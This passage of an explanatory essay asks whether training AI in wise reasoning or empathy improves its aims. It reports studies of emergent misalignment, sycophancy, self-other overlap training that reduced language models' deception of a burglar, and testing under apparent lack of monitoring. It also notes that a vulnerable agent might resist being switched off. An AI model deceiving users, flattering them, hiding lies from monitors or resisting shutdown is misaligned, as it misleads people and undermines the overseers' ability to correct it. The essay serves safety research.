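The first step of the danger argument is less secure than it looks, because training a language model on a narrow task can change its character more broadly. Earlier research found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect under a wide range of conditions. According to OpenAI, some affected models' reasoning included references to playing a "bad boy" character. A small amount of further fine-tuning could reverse the change, even when the new examples were unrelated to the original ones.

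Something like this could also happen in a good direction. Examples of wise reasoning tend to feature people who listen to each other and look for a fair solution, and a model trained on them might pick up their decency along with the skill. This is probably the best reason to hope that the proposal would improve a language model's aims. But the improvement would come from the characters in the examples, not the skill, so a model that learned humility from stories about patient, self-critical fraudsters might end up with worse aims.

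Kindness may also be harder to instil in models than malice. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Lulla, whose team trained the dark triad models, told Crable that models given strongly prosocial prompts become "just kind of neutral". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user's beliefs.

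### Giving an AI a stake in others' welfare

If understanding people isn't enough, developers could try to add something closer to concern. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognizing feelings and performing sympathy, which is roughly what a sociopath does. They want AI systems to be vulnerable themselves and to respond to harm to others. Damasio, a co-author, told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

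*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests this idea in simulations. In the simplest, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step unless the agent eats. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. The first agent earns a reward for reducing its drive, which measures how far its energy is from the desired state. Low energy adds about 2.94 to the drive.

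In one condition the agent could see its partner's energy but had no stake in it, which is a simple form of cognitive empathy. In another, the researchers gave it a stake by adding half the partner's drive to its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

The agents that could see the partner's need but had no stake hardly ever helped. Those with a stake did help, and those that could also see the need gave food more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

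To see why, suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing food gives the agent a 10% chance of losing energy, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. It gets nothing in return unless it has a stake in its partner's state. If half the partner's drive is added to its own, it gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. Over a single step, helping is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. The experiment shows that an agent can have perfect information about someone's need and ignore it. It doesn't show that concern emerges from understanding, because the agents were following their rewards.

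In a larger simulation, agents had to infer their partner's state from its expressions. Some learned to do this from how their own states produced such expressions, while others used an untrained decoder, which amounted to guessing. The table shows the average number of steps each pair survived in the version where the agent used the decoded state.

| | Untrained at reading the partner | Trained at reading the partner |
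|---|---|---|
| No stake in the partner | 295 | 342 |
| Stake in the partner | 1,182 | 2,812 |

Training more than doubled survival when the agent had a stake but made little difference otherwise. This fits the claim that training amplifies good aims. The simulation didn't test whether training also amplifies bad aims, because it included no agents that gained from a partner's distress.

The approach has its own dangers. A vulnerable agent has a reason to protect itself, including from people who want to switch it off, and a weight of 0.5 means it counts its own trouble twice as heavily as anyone else's. An agent that feels bad when it detects distress could also feel better by looking away, as people sometimes do. *Artificial consciousness* reports a further objection, that a conscious machine might be able to suffer. One researcher has called for a moratorium on work toward artificial consciousness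 until 2050 for this reason. Yoshida and Man's agents are tiny programs that adjust an energy number, but whether a much more elaborate system could suffer might be a serious question.

### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal with a different method. They drew on brain research in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to someone else's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less. They suggest that because a model has no reason to mislead itself, it may mislead others less if it processes them the way it processes itself.

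Self-other overlap training uses pairs of nearly identical texts. In one, the model intends to steal something and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. Each text produces a long list of numbers, called activations, inside the model. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two lists. If the lists were only (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), this would be 0.16, and halving the gap between them would reduce it to 0.04.

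They then tested the models on a story in which the model and Bob, a burglar, both want to steal the same expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in. The table shows how often each model sent him to the wrong room.

| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
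| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability fell slightly in the two larger models and not at all in the smallest. The rate of deceptive responses before training depends on the set-up. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%.

The training carried over unevenly to new stories. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, while Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the other two fell below 7%.

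Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on simple agents moving around a simulated space, where one could lure another into a trap. After the training, the agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the researchers still rewarded it for luring the other. The continued reward makes this a more demanding test, but the overlap training also continued, so an agent might go back to luring if that training stopped.

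The language models may simply have learned to name the room with the valuable object whoever asks, since that is the room a model would recommend to itself. One way to test this would be to have Bob ask for the room with the cheap object. An honest model would name that room, while a model that had learned the shortcut would still name the one with the valuable object. Bob is a burglar, so it's also debatable whether helping him find the valuables is an improvement.

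Critics worry more about the method working too well, because a good assistant has to keep its own situation apart from the user's. If someone asks for lunch, it should feed them, not recharge its own battery. Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this by giving the model and Bob different views of where an object was. Two of the models could still always say where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys could 95% of the time. But the test is about beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps track of what Bob wants when Bob wants something different.

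*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method for relying mainly on intuition, and points out that it works only if researchers correctly identify how a model represents itself and others. A very capable AI might also notice that it isn't Bob and drop the habit when it becomes an obstacle. However, the method changes how a model processes a situation instead of rewarding honest-looking answers, so a model can't pass the training just by pretending to be honest.

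Self-other overlap is in some ways the opposite of perspective-taking, which depends on keeping another person's view distinct from one's own. If self-other overlap does make models more honest, that would support the idea that concern for others has to be trained separately from skill in understanding them.

### What a training experiment should measure

A good experiment would start with models whose aims the researchers already know, such as Lulla's dark versions and their ordinary counterparts. To separate the skill from the characters who display it, one group would learn wise reasoning from stories about kind people, a second would learn equally skilful reasoning from stories about ruthless people, and a third would train on something unrelated. The next table gives made-up results for the dark models, showing how many people they harm in 100 opportunities.

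| Training | If skill restrains aims | If skill amplifies aims | If the characters matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wise reasoning, kind characters | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Wise reasoning, ruthless characters | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Without the last row, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in harm came from the skill or from the characters.

Tests of this training should measure models' behavior rather than their descriptions of themselves. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with the choices they made, and found that 75% of the models significantly overestimated their altruism.

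The tests should also give the models many opportunities to do harm, including some that appear unmonitored, because the calibrated AI in the earlier example looked safer until its seventeenth opportunity. Researchers should check whether the models have become more likely to flatter users. They should also repeat the tests after some further unrelated training, because if a little fine-tuning can undo bad character, it may undo good character too.

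Finally, they should measure how well people and monitoring programs can still catch the models, because a model that lies no more often than before can do more harm if its lies are harder to spot.
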